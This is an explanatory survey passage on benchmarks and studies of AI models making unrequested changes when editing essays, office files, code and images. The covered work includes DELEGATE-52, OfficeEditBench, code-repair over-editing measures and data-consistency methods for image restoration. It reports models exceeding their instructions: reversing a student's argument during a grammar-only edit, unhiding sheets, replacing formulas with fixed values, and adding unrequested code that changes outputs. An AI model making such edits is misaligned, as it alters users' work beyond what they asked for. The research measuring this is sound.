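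The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five prompts. The prompts asked for a general revision, minimal edits, grammar corrections only, completion of the essay, or an expansion of its ideas. The researchers then compared the models' versions with the students' own revisions.

The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network calculates from texts. Texts with similar content usually get similar numbers. The students' revisions moved the embeddings a little, in many different directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. The shifts were largest when the models completed or expanded the essays, but they were also considerable when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

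The embeddings alone don't establish that the models changed anyone's argument. Changing "not ready" to "now ready" reverses a claim but may barely affect the embedding of a whole essay, while rewriting the essay in formal English may affect it a lot even if every claim stays the same. The plots also lose much of the information in each embedding by reducing it to two dimensions. The researchers found the same pattern with other embedding models, so it isn't specific to one model, but all embeddings mix style with content to some extent.

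Word counts give firmer evidence of change, though mainly in style. Even when prompted to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models' changes make essays sound more formal and less personal, which may account for much of the shared direction in the embeddings.

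Some edits reversed an argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer made sense, and made it more confident by dropping the "perhaps". Abdulhai and colleagues say, based on their own reading, that conclusions changed frequently. Counting changed claims, as researchers do for summaries, would provide stronger evidence.

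In the main experiments the models also received the expert's feedback, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. A model told to correct only the grammar therefore also had advice on improving the argument, and may have acted on both. The feedback can't explain all the changes, because the models changed the essays' emotional tone even more without it. All three models were small and cheap. Larger models may follow such instructions better, although Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model, still overcorrected when Karpo and Chernodub gave it a plain request.

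Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini. About half of the 55 used it for little or none of their text, and their essays resembled those of the people who wrote alone. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without AI, a relative increase that would raise a 30% share to about 51%.

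The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but the participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, so their essays might have been neutral anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. The experiment is also more about writing with AI than about editing, so the 86 essays are better evidence about unrequested changes.

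### Twenty edits in a row

People increasingly give a model a document for a series of edits and check only the final version. Testing how faithfully the model edits would normally require a correct version of the document after every edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this requirement by using edits that can be undone.

Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles, sheet music and crystallography files. One document is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation. The first instruction tells the model to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense. A second tells it to merge those files back into one, in order of date. If *s* is the original ledger, σ is the edit and σ⁻¹ is its inverse, a perfect model gives:

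σ⁻¹(σ(*s*)) = *s*

The original therefore serves as the reference. The model performs each step in a new session, so it has no access to earlier versions of the document. Ten round trips make a chain of twenty edits.

Merging the files might produce a ledger with the same entries in a different layout. The researchers therefore wrote a parser for each kind of document, which extracts the content into a standard form, and a formula for comparing two versions. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot. General measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, agreed only moderately with these scores.

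The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows the average percentage of content that some of them preserved.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with basic tools | 89.2 | 75.4 | 68.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
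| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

A short test can be misleading. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but Kimi had preserved far more after twenty.

Most of the damage came from sudden losses, although the average scores declined steadily. In 38% of Gemini's chains, the score dropped by at least ten points in a single round trip, and drops of this size accounted for 86% of its total loss. Many documents therefore stayed nearly intact while others lost a great deal. A user who finds no errors in the first few edits has little assurance that the next one will be accurate.

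The type of damage also changes as models improve. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept the right number of items but got some of them wrong. Those errors are harder to notice, because a ledger with thirty wrong amounts still has the expected number of entries.

Python code was the main exception. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models had preserved at least 98% of it, the researchers' threshold for calling a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that threshold for only 11 of the 52 kinds of document. Models generally did better with code and other highly structured text than with prose. Laban and colleagues note that this fits earlier findings that models do best in fields where a program can check their answers, which makes training easier.

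The damage was worse in longer documents. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000. The main test also included some related documents that the model didn't need, and removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%. Users can apply this by giving the model only the files an edit requires.

The researchers expected tools to help, since a model that can run code could change one entry without retyping the rest. They gave four OpenAI models simple tools to read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by an average of 6 percentage points. The models had more text to process, and they often wrote out whole files anyway. Many tasks needed judgment as well as computation, such as deciding which category an expense belongs to.

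These scores don't separate unrequested changes from mistakes in the requested ones. If a model makes an arithmetic error while converting a ledger into euros and back, the score falls even though the model changed nothing outside the request. The tests also differ from ordinary use, since few people undo every edit they ask for, and many of the tasks reorganise a whole document, which is harder than fixing a paragraph. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how much damage to expect in a typical user's document.

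Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper attracted wide discussion, makes a similar point. The researchers call the benchmark a stress test that didn't measure whether users got what they wanted. They also note that their tools were much simpler than commercial systems, which can limit the damage by checking the output and using software designed for each kind of file. This is plausible, but the notes give no scores for such systems. The researchers stand by the main result, a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for the strongest models.

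The results are already somewhat dated. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, released sixteen months later, and all three leading developers have since released stronger models. These probably preserve more, but measuring how much would require running the benchmark again.

The method also works for pictures. In a small trial with nine image models, none scored above 65% after two edits, and the best scored about 30% after twenty. Anyone editing a photograph repeatedly is therefore better off starting each new version from the original where possible.

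### Contracts for office files

One correction in an office file may require several others. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) describes a workbook that gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of the correct 20,075,477. Someone asks an AI agent to correct the figure and update the slides for a meeting. The agent has to change the workbook, the chart in the slides and any conclusions that depend on the figure. It must not change the raw records or the figures for other states and months.

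Wu and Wu's benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 tasks that involve editing spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. Each task has a contract that lists the required changes and the protected content, which can include formulas, notes and formatting as well as visible text. A program checks the output against the contract, and the output passes only if it satisfies every item. Fifty of the tasks are easy and require one small edit to one file. Another 50 are hard, and each involves a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document that have to stay consistent.

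The researchers tested three AI products: OpenAI's Codex, ByteDance's Doubao and an office agent called WorkBuddy. The table shows how many tasks each passed.

| Product | Easy (50) | Medium (70) | Hard (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 43 | 37 | 0 |
| Codex | 42 | 44 | 0 |
| Doubao | 29 | 35 | 0 |

Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks but fulfilled only 42 of the contracts. All eight failures were spreadsheets in which a hidden worksheet called "Lists" had become visible. Wu and Wu don't suggest that this made the spreadsheets unusable, but people often hide a sheet because colleagues don't need it or shouldn't alter it. Someone who asked for a new date in one cell is unlikely to look for such a change.

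No product passed a hard task, although nearly all the outputs were files that opened normally. This is partly because a product had to pass every check to pass a task. WorkBuddy's records contain about 40 checks for each hard task, and an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would pass all 40 only about 13% of the time. No product made all the required changes in any hard task either, so overly strict protection checks don't fully explain the failures. Codex averaged 44 out of 100 for required changes and 80 for protected content. It changed protected document text in all 49 hard tasks for which it returned usable files.

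Three of WorkBuddy's medium tasks show how an edit can look right and still damage a file:

- In one spreadsheet the displayed values were correct, but they no longer updated when the source data changed. WorkBuddy's operator reported that it had replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number.
- A report gained a new rule that a flight is late after 15 minutes, but its summary still listed a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time.
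- In another document, WorkBuddy changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance and dropped the existing condition that the supplier must first send a valid invoice.

The first and third faults are over-editing, and the second is under-editing. A rule that favoured the smallest possible edit would make under-editing more common, so the contracts list required changes as well as protected content.

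The automatic verdicts are sometimes wrong. In one task, the checker rejected the exact electricity figure in Codex's chart because its own reference value was rounded and 23 megawatt-hours too high. In another, Codex's notes explained that the figures excluded cancelled flights, but the checker required a particular Chinese phrase. Wu and Wu report both cases and left the scores unchanged. For the hard tasks, the checker accepted all 50 reference solutions and rejected all 50 unedited inputs, so the contracts can be fulfilled. Nobody has yet compared its verdicts with those of independent human reviewers.

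The comparison between products is also imprecise. Some had retries, and the researchers couldn't confirm that all the products worked under the same conditions. The hard tasks reuse four business scenarios, so they are less varied than 50 separate tasks would be. The totals therefore don't establish which product is best. The individual faults are more informative, because anyone can open the files and see whether a hidden sheet has appeared.

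### Rewriting a file or patching it

A model can edit a document by writing the whole thing out again or by sending a patch, an instruction to replace one passage. A program applies the patch and leaves the rest of the text as it was.

Rewriting a whole document gives a model many more chances to make an accidental change than patching it does. Suppose a model makes an average of one accidental change per 20,000 tokens it copies. If it rewrites a 4,000-token document, the chance of at least one such change is about 18% after one rewrite and 98% after twenty. With 50-token patches, the chance is about 0.25% after one edit and 5% after twenty. Real errors come in clusters, as DELEGATE-52's sudden losses show, so these figures only illustrate how the two methods differ.

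Rewriting a document also requires more output than patching it. *LEDGER* (2026), which tests edits to documents of up to 100,000 tokens, points out that the output needed to regenerate a document grows in proportion to its length, while the output for a patch depends only on the size of the change.

*PatchWrite* (2026) provides the most direct comparison between repairing a document by patch and rewriting more of its text. The researchers planted eight kinds of fault, such as a wrong number or a missing bracket, in 24 AI-drafted manuscripts. Both methods produced files that the typesetting program could compile into a finished document, but the rewrites also damaged lines unrelated to the fault. The score for preserved content was 1.00 with patches and 0.00 without them for every kind of fault. Such an absolute result is probably due partly to the design of the test, so it doesn't show how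 often rewriting causes damage in everyday use. It does show that a file can pass an obvious check, such as compiling, and still contain new errors.

Another approach is to limit the kinds of change a model can make. *RLDE* (2026) describes a model that edits only through a small set of operations. About 12% of its edits were unnecessary, compared with 22% for GPT-4. GPT-4 is a very old model, and RLDE's training also penalised changes in meaning, so the restricted operations may explain only part of the difference.

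A model that patches a document while looking only at the passage it is replacing may miss other passages that depend on that one, as happened with the late flight. To address this, LEDGER maps which parts of a document depend on each other and retrieves those parts for each edit. Patches are also not useful for requests that affect too much of the text, such as reorganising a report or changing its tone throughout.

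A patch can alter only one cell and still make the wrong change, such as replacing a formula with a fixed number. Even after a small edit, the software may save the whole office file again and lose some of its settings. This might be how Codex's hidden sheets became visible, although Wu and Wu didn't trace the cause.

For most small edits, patches are the safer default. Instructions to preserve the rest of the file also help, as they do for code. If a model returns only a complete document, the user can compare it with the input in a program that marks every difference, which gives them much the same control as a copyeditor's tracked changes. For spreadsheets, the program should compare formulas and hidden sheets as well as visible values.

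## Unrequested changes to code

A function in a collection of Python exercises had a fault that a one-line change would fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to check inputs, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair. Zhu and colleagues, who report the case, gave the function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs all passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

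A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It doesn't record how much of the code is new, and it can't reveal a change in behaviour on inputs it doesn't try. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix this invented function, which should return the average of a list of scores:

```
def average(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores) + 1
```

Deleting "+ 1" is enough, but a model might also add a line that returns 0 for an empty list, where the original would stop with an error. If the tests use only non-empty lists, the code passes with or without that line. But a school that relied on the error to find classes with missing results would now see an average of 0.

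Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. A model could try to refactor this function by using Python's ready-made function for averages. That would be tidier, but the ready-made function produces a different kind of error for an empty list, which the rest of the program may not handle. Even when unrequested refactoring is correct, the programmer has to read all of it to confirm that.

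### Measuring edits against a known repair

Zhu and colleagues introduced the faults themselves, so they knew how small each repair could be. They took 400 problems with working solutions from BigCodeBench, an existing collection, and made one or two small changes to each solution, such as replacing "<" with "<=" or reversing a sort order. They kept only the versions that failed the tests. The functions averaged about ten lines. Half of the known repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or bracket), and none affects more than two lines.

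Their formula for excess edit distance is:

excess = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

*C* is the faulty function, *G* is the known repair and *M* is the model's version. The distance *d* between two versions is the fewest token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer one. Comments and formatting don't count.

If a function has 50 tokens and the known repair replaces one of them, the repair's distance is 1/50, or 0.02. If the model replaces ten tokens, its distance is 10/50, or 0.20, and the excess is 0.18. If the model makes the right replacement but also adds 50 new tokens, its distance is 51/100, or 0.51, and the excess is 0.49.

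A short edit can still make a function harder to follow, so the researchers also calculated added cognitive complexity, which is the score of the model's code minus that of the known repair. The score goes up by one for an extra "if" and by two for an "if" inside a loop, because nested code is harder to read.

To check both measures, three programmers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority agreed, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review in 95% of cases and more faithful to the original in 97%. Added complexity matched the majority view only about 70% of the time. The panel was small and made up of the researchers' acquaintances, but its members agreed closely with one another.

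### Differences between models and the effect of one instruction

The researchers asked each model to fix the function, then repeated the request with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added. The table shows some results for models that reason before answering. The excess is measured only on repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Pass rate, plain request | Excess, plain request | Pass rate, with the clause | Excess, with the clause |
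|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

The two Claude models show that a high pass rate doesn't require large edits. Across 50 model settings, the clause lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced added complexity by 26.6%. The excess fell in every setting, and the average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points.

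Stricter wording worked even better in a trial with the small model Qwen3-14B. Its excess was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the clause, 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. The pass rate stayed at about 80%. However, every fault in this benchmark can be fixed by changing at most two lines. A fixed limit would be riskier with real bugs, because a model might leave a larger repair half finished.

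With the plain request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models compared, but it made GPT-5.5's repairs considerably more complex. With the clause, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were more faithful when they reasoned, and DeepSeek V3.2 was less faithful. In one family of models, larger versions repaired more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 in the version with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 in the version with 32 billion.

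### What the models add

Zhu and colleagues also classified 530 working repairs from five models. Each repair had an excess of at least 0.5 and could belong to several categories.

| Kind of change | Share of repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation: broad checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | Asked to fix a function with a faulty check on numeric data, GPT-5.5 added support for other input formats, a check for infinite values and new plot labels |
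| Data-flow rewrite: solving the task afresh | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with new dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift: different outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 saved processor measurements as one long list instead of one record per line |
| Feature accretion: unrequested extras | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 added average lines, a legend and a grid to a plot |
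| Dependency fallback: backup data or resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 added its own list of common words in case the usual list was missing |

Contract drift is the most dangerous of these, because another program may depend on the old output. For example, a program that reads one measurement per line could fail when it receives a single long list. Contract drift is also the least certain category. GPT-5.5 devised the categories and did the labelling, and when five models independently labelled a sample, they agreed only moderately on contract drift.

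Models over-edit even when the bug isn't difficult. Errors in list slices, where the code selects the wrong stretch of a list, led to the largest average excess, 0.353, although the models repaired 87% of them. The researchers suggest that a model may treat a tiny slip as a sign of a wider problem, such as missing checks, and so change code that was otherwise correct.

### Precision and recall in debugging

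The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures over-editing with precision and recall, much as the tests of grammar correction do. Each program contains one to four planted single-line bugs. To check whether a model fixed a particular bug, the benchmark takes the correct program, replaces that bug's known fix with the model's nearest edits, and reruns the tests. Recall is the share of bugs the model fixed, and precision is the share of its edited lines that the fixes needed. If a model fixes both bugs in a program but edits ten lines when only two needed changing, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%. The benchmark gives credit for up to two extra lines per bug when the model's own fix needs them.

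All the models in this table had instructions to make minimal edits.

| Model | Programs passing all tests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 79.0% | 71.2% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 83.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 71.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 81.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 77.2% | 65.8% |

DeepSeek had the highest pass rate of the nine models tested, yet more than half of its edited lines were unnecessary. Its recall was lower than its pass rate, even though a program shouldn't pass with a bug still in it. This can happen when a model rewrites so much that the scoring software can no longer match its edits to individual bugs.

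The researchers made this set deliberately hard by removing 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly, so precision on everyday bugs is probably higher than these percentages. Newer models did better in a separate test with longer bugs, some in real software projects. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached 77.8% precision. GPT-5.5 reached only 60.9%, although it passed the tests on 84.3% of the programs.

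When the researchers removed the instruction to make minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's dropped below 20%. This supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that a short instruction has a large effect. Models that could revise their work after seeing the test results passed more often, but their precision stayed the same or fell. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision. When a test failed, the models often responded with another broad rewrite. Training may encourage this habit, since *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) found that over-editing grew steadily worse when models were rewarded only for correct repairs.

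### What editing benchmarks overlook

Unlike planted bugs, most requests to change code have no known solution to compare against. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) evaluates models on 105 hand-written Python editing problems, some of which ask for new features. It measures excess code as the share of changed lines that the tests never run. GPT-4, the best model at the time, passed 63% of the problems with detailed instructions and 52% with brief ones, and wrote little excess code by this measure.

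The measure detects a new function that nothing uses, but it misses many other unnecessary changes. If a model adds ten lines of input checks that run on every call to a function, the tests will run them too, so none counts as excess. The same is true of a needless rewrite of a correct line.

*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected requests from nearly 500 developers at work. Real requests are often vague, such as "fix this" with a few lines of code highlighted. The typical highlighted passage was 138 tokens long, in a file of about 4,500. Models must write out the whole file again, so about 97% of their output would normally be a copy of code the developer hadn't highlighted. The best of 40 models, Claude Sonnet 4, passed 64.8% of the problems, but the score depends only on tests and doesn't measure how well a model preserved the rest of the file.

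In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) examined how much the tests in both benchmarks could detect. CanItEdit, the benchmark from *Can It Edit?*, typically has 13 tests per problem, which together run nearly all of the code. EDIT-Bench typically has four, which run 40% of the file. They looked more closely at 39 EDIT-Bench problems whose tests ran less than three-quarters of the edited lines. In 59% of these, the tests would miss changes outside the requested edit. An AI model helped make these judgements, so the percentage is approximate.

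One problem is to add dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers, so a model could add them correctly, also change the size of the network's image filters, and still pass.

Other tests rejected acceptable code. Every model failed the same 15 problems, and the auditors traced 11 of these failures to the benchmark itself. One test searched the code for a particular phrase, so it rejected a recommended way of recording errors that used different wording. But the models caused some failures. When a developer asked for a new function to save a table, five of the twelve models examined removed the existing function that printed the table.

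### Editing code that another model wrote

Programmers often switch between AI models, so one model may edit code that another wrote. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this leads to larger edits. The researchers had five models write their own working versions of functions from open-source projects in the programming language Rust. Each model then made the same changes to every version, including its own. The researchers scored the size of each edit from 0 (the smallest that any of the five models made on that task) to 1 (the largest).

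The four open models made smaller edits to their own code than to the others' code in 14 of 16 comparisons, and seven of these differences were statistically significant. Qwen3.5, for example, averaged 0.24 on its own functions and between 0.27 and 0.38 on the others'. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't follow the pattern, averaging 0.32 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.33 on the rest.

Differences in style could explain the larger edits. In one case, Olmo 3 7B renamed the variable "tmp_dir" to "td" in a function by Qwen3.5 without being asked. But the scores measure the total size of an edit, and the smallest edit needed for each task is unknown, so some of the additional changes may have been necessary. The models also succeeded in writing different functions, and the comparison used 549 tasks based on Qwen3.5's code but only 68 based on Olmo 3 7B's, so differences between the tasks could account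 for part of the gap.

Strict instructions to change only what the task required didn't reliably make Olmo 3 7B's edits smaller. The edits became slightly smaller on code written by three of the models and larger on code written by the other two. This differs from Zhu and colleagues' results, perhaps because Olmo 3 7B is a small model that failed most of these tasks anyway. The tasks were also harder than undoing a planted fault.

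### Changes across whole repositories

A coding agent can add tests and documentation to a software project as well as code. The people who maintain these projects often object to large changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting. Nearly 40% of the agent-written requests combined several tasks, and excessive size was among the top three reasons for rejection.

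Size alone is a crude measure, though. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) found that Claude Opus made larger changes than the human developers on one benchmark and smaller ones on another. A developer's solution is a useful comparison but not necessarily the right size, and long, explicit code can be easier to review than short, dense code.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, therefore tested whether each part of a change was necessary. They analysed 7,660 successful solutions by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. They split each solution into blocks of changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. They did the same with the human developers' solutions.

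On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real Python problems, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. But of the changed blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, 61% were themselves tests and 13% were documentation. Counting only code, an average of 88.7% of a model's blocks were necessary, compared with 86.4% of a developer's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers, and three Gemini Flash models left more.

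The comparison with developers depends on how one decides which code is necessary. Tests don't cover everything a developer intended, so the researchers also ran a stricter check that looked for differences in behaviour. On this check, the models did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers instead of 2.3 points better. The stricter check favours the developers because it treats their solution as the standard of correct behaviour. The safest reading is that current agents and people write a similar share of unnecessary code on these problems, even though the agents' changes are much larger overall.

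The results were worse on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features. Code made up 58% of the surplus blocks. Models that solved more of the tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, so choosing a model by its success rate could mean more over-editing.

These findings don't contradict the results for single functions. Zhu and colleagues measured how far a model's edit departs from a tiny known fix, while a real bug may need changes in several places and leave less room for unnecessary ones. The remedies may also differ, since Goel and colleagues cite a study in which instructions to make minimal changes barely helped at the repository level.

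### Whether the extra checks are useful

A programmer might welcome some of these additions. A check for missing values could prevent a later crash, but it counts as a fault when every repair is compared with the smallest one.

Zhu and colleagues tested part of this objection by having one person review 100 working repairs with a large excess. The reviewer, who didn't know which model wrote each repair, found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative repairs and couldn't decide about four, so 82.3% of the 96 clear cases contained unnecessary edits. With only one reviewer and 100 repairs, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. The audit shows that a large excess usually reflects over-editing and not just a different way of fixing the bug. But the reviewer judged only whether the repair needed the edits, not whether anyone would want them.

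Other evidence suggests that few of the additions are harmless safety checks. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examined a sample of repairs that fixed every bug but had imperfect precision. About 67% of the unneeded edits altered code that was already correct, and about 10% added redundant checks. Only 1.9% of the repairs had lost points for fixing a real bug that the researchers had overlooked. Goel and colleagues tested unneeded code blocks in whole repositories and found that 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error. The other 11% were checks that had no effect or repeated existing ones.

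A model often lacks the information to determine whether a change in behaviour is an improvement. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a request to let astropy, an astronomy library, write extra header rows in a table. A model working alone did this with a 24-line change that passed the hidden tests. In a second attempt, other AI models reviewed the plan, and one review raised the question of what would happen if a user read a table separately. The agent added a function for that case and removed an existing setting, and the result failed the tests.

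Added tests are easier to justify than other unrequested changes, because they don't change what the program does. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the finished code to see which tests would catch them. The agents' new tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files. A maintainer who doesn't want the new tests in a one-line repair can delete them without affecting the program.

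Removing unneeded code automatically is difficult. When Goel and colleagues asked agents to check their own changes, the agents found 36% of the unneeded code, but about a third of what they flagged was necessary. Software that removed blocks and reran the tests available to the agent found 67%, but more than half of what it removed was necessary. About one in nine of the trimmed solutions no longer solved the problem. Both methods are therefore better for flagging code for a programmer to review than for deleting it automatically.

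## Training image models to keep to their input

A restoration model learns to produce whatever lowers its loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. Developers choose the formula for the loss, so they largely decide whether the model blurs an unclear detail or invents one. They can also run a calculation that makes the output consistent with the input, or show the user more than one version of the picture.

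### What different losses teach

Squared error is lowest for averages, which is why flat grey was the best output in the two-pixel example. Adversarial training adds a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell the restoration model's outputs from real photographs. The restoration model's loss falls when the discriminator mistakes an output for a photograph. The discriminator can easily spot blur, so the restoration model learns to draw a sharp edge, whether or not the original had one there.

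Diffusion models also train on squared error, but the network learns to predict the noise that a program has added to a real picture. Each prediction is still an average of the possibilities, but when the model generates a picture, it removes only a little noise at each step. The random starting point pushes the picture towards one possibility, and later steps make that possibility sharper.

Developers often combine losses in a weighted sum:

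loss = squared error + *λ* × realism penalty

In the two-pixel example, let the realism penalty be the squared distance per pixel to the nearer of (50, 150) and (150, 50). An output of (100 − *a*, 100 + *a*) has an average loss of 2,500 + *a*² + *λ*(50 − *a*)², which is lowest when *a* = 50*λ*/(1 + *λ*).

| Weight *λ* | Best output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (100, 100) | 2,500 |
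| 1 | (75, 125) | 3,125 |
| 4 | (60, 140) | 4,100 |
| Very large | Nearly (50, 150) | Nearly 5,000 |

The mirror image of each output scores equally well, so a larger weight only makes the model guess more boldly.

### Making the output fit the input

If the forward model *A* is known and the input *y* has no noise, a program can force the output to agree with the input exactly:

*x̂* = *A*⁺*y* + (*I* − *A*⁺*A*)*z*

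Here *z* is the model's guess, *x̂* is the corrected output and *I* leaves a picture unchanged. *A*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *A*, which turns an input back into a full-sized picture. If *A* averages a block of pixels, *A*⁺ copies that average into every pixel of the block.

Suppose the known mean of two pixels is 100 and the model guesses (70, 150). The calculation has four steps:

1. Copy the known mean into both pixels, which gives (100, 100). The input fixes this part.
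2. Average the guess and copy the result, which gives (110, 110).
3. Subtract this from the guess, which leaves (−40, +40). The model is free to choose this part.
4. Add the two parts, which gives (60, 140).

The mean is now 100, as it would be for any guess. Applying *A* to the output gives *AA*⁺*y* + (*A* − *AA*⁺*A*)*z*. A pseudo-inverse satisfies *AA*⁺*A* = *A*, so the second term is zero and the first equals *y*.

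If the original is (50, 150), the correction halves the squared error from 200 to 100. If the original is (150, 50), the output is wrong by 90 at each pixel but still fits the input perfectly.

*Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) applies this correction at every step of a diffusion model. The network estimates the clean picture, then the program corrects the estimate and adds noise again before the next step, so the network can adapt the invented part to the fixed part. The method uses an existing diffusion model without extra training. It can also colour a grey photograph. In that case, *A* averages the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and *A*⁺ copies the grey value into all three.

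Agreement with the input limits only part of the error. *Flow Map Denoisers* describes a model that users can adjust between accurate and natural-looking outputs. In one test on pictures of animals with missing pixels, the more natural setting increased the typical error by 4.3 grey levels, but increased the mismatch at the known pixels by only about 0.3.

### Noise and unknown damage

Exact agreement with the input is harmful when the input is noisy. If noise raises the recorded mean from 100 to 106, the correction turns a perfect guess of (50, 150) into (56, 156). When Wang and colleagues enlarged noisy pictures of faces sixteenfold, the plain method copied the noise into the output and had a PSNR of 13.1 decibels. A version that weakens the correction according to the noise level reached 19.4 decibels, but someone has to estimate the noise level first.

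A wrong forward model causes a similar problem. Suppose the camera gave the first pixel a weight of 70% and the second 30%. The original (50, 150) would produce an input of 80. A program that assumed a plain average would change even a perfect guess to (30, 130) to make the average 80.

Old photographs rarely come with a record of their damage, so Wang and colleagues assumed that it consisted of lost colour, a fourfold reduction in size and damaged areas, which they marked by hand. The restored photographs look convincing, but the guarantee covers only this assumed damage, which may differ from the actual damage to the print.

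The assumed damage also affects which faces appear to match a degraded picture. *CDI* (2025) shows three versions of a face, one with different hair, one with closed eyes and one with glasses. When each is blurred by a different amount, all three closely resemble the same degraded picture.

Man, Ohayon and colleagues (2025), in *Proxies for Distortion and Consistency with Applications for Real-World Image Restoration*, trained a network to estimate from a degraded image how much blur, shrinking, noise and JPEG compression it has undergone. The restoration model uses these estimates to stay close to the input. In one example, an earlier method left out an ear visible in the degraded picture and another erased part of an eyebrow, while the new method kept both. The new method also fitted real photographs better than the earlier methods, but this comparison favours it because the same estimator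 guided the restoration and scored it. The estimator cannot describe other kinds of damage, such as scratches or fading.

### A reward for matching content

Data consistency can't improve the part of the picture that the input leaves open. To improve that part, developers can train a model further with a reward for matching the reference. GPT-4o's hallucination score is hard to use as this reward because it is expensive to compute for every training picture. The score also comes as text, so a program can't easily calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect it.

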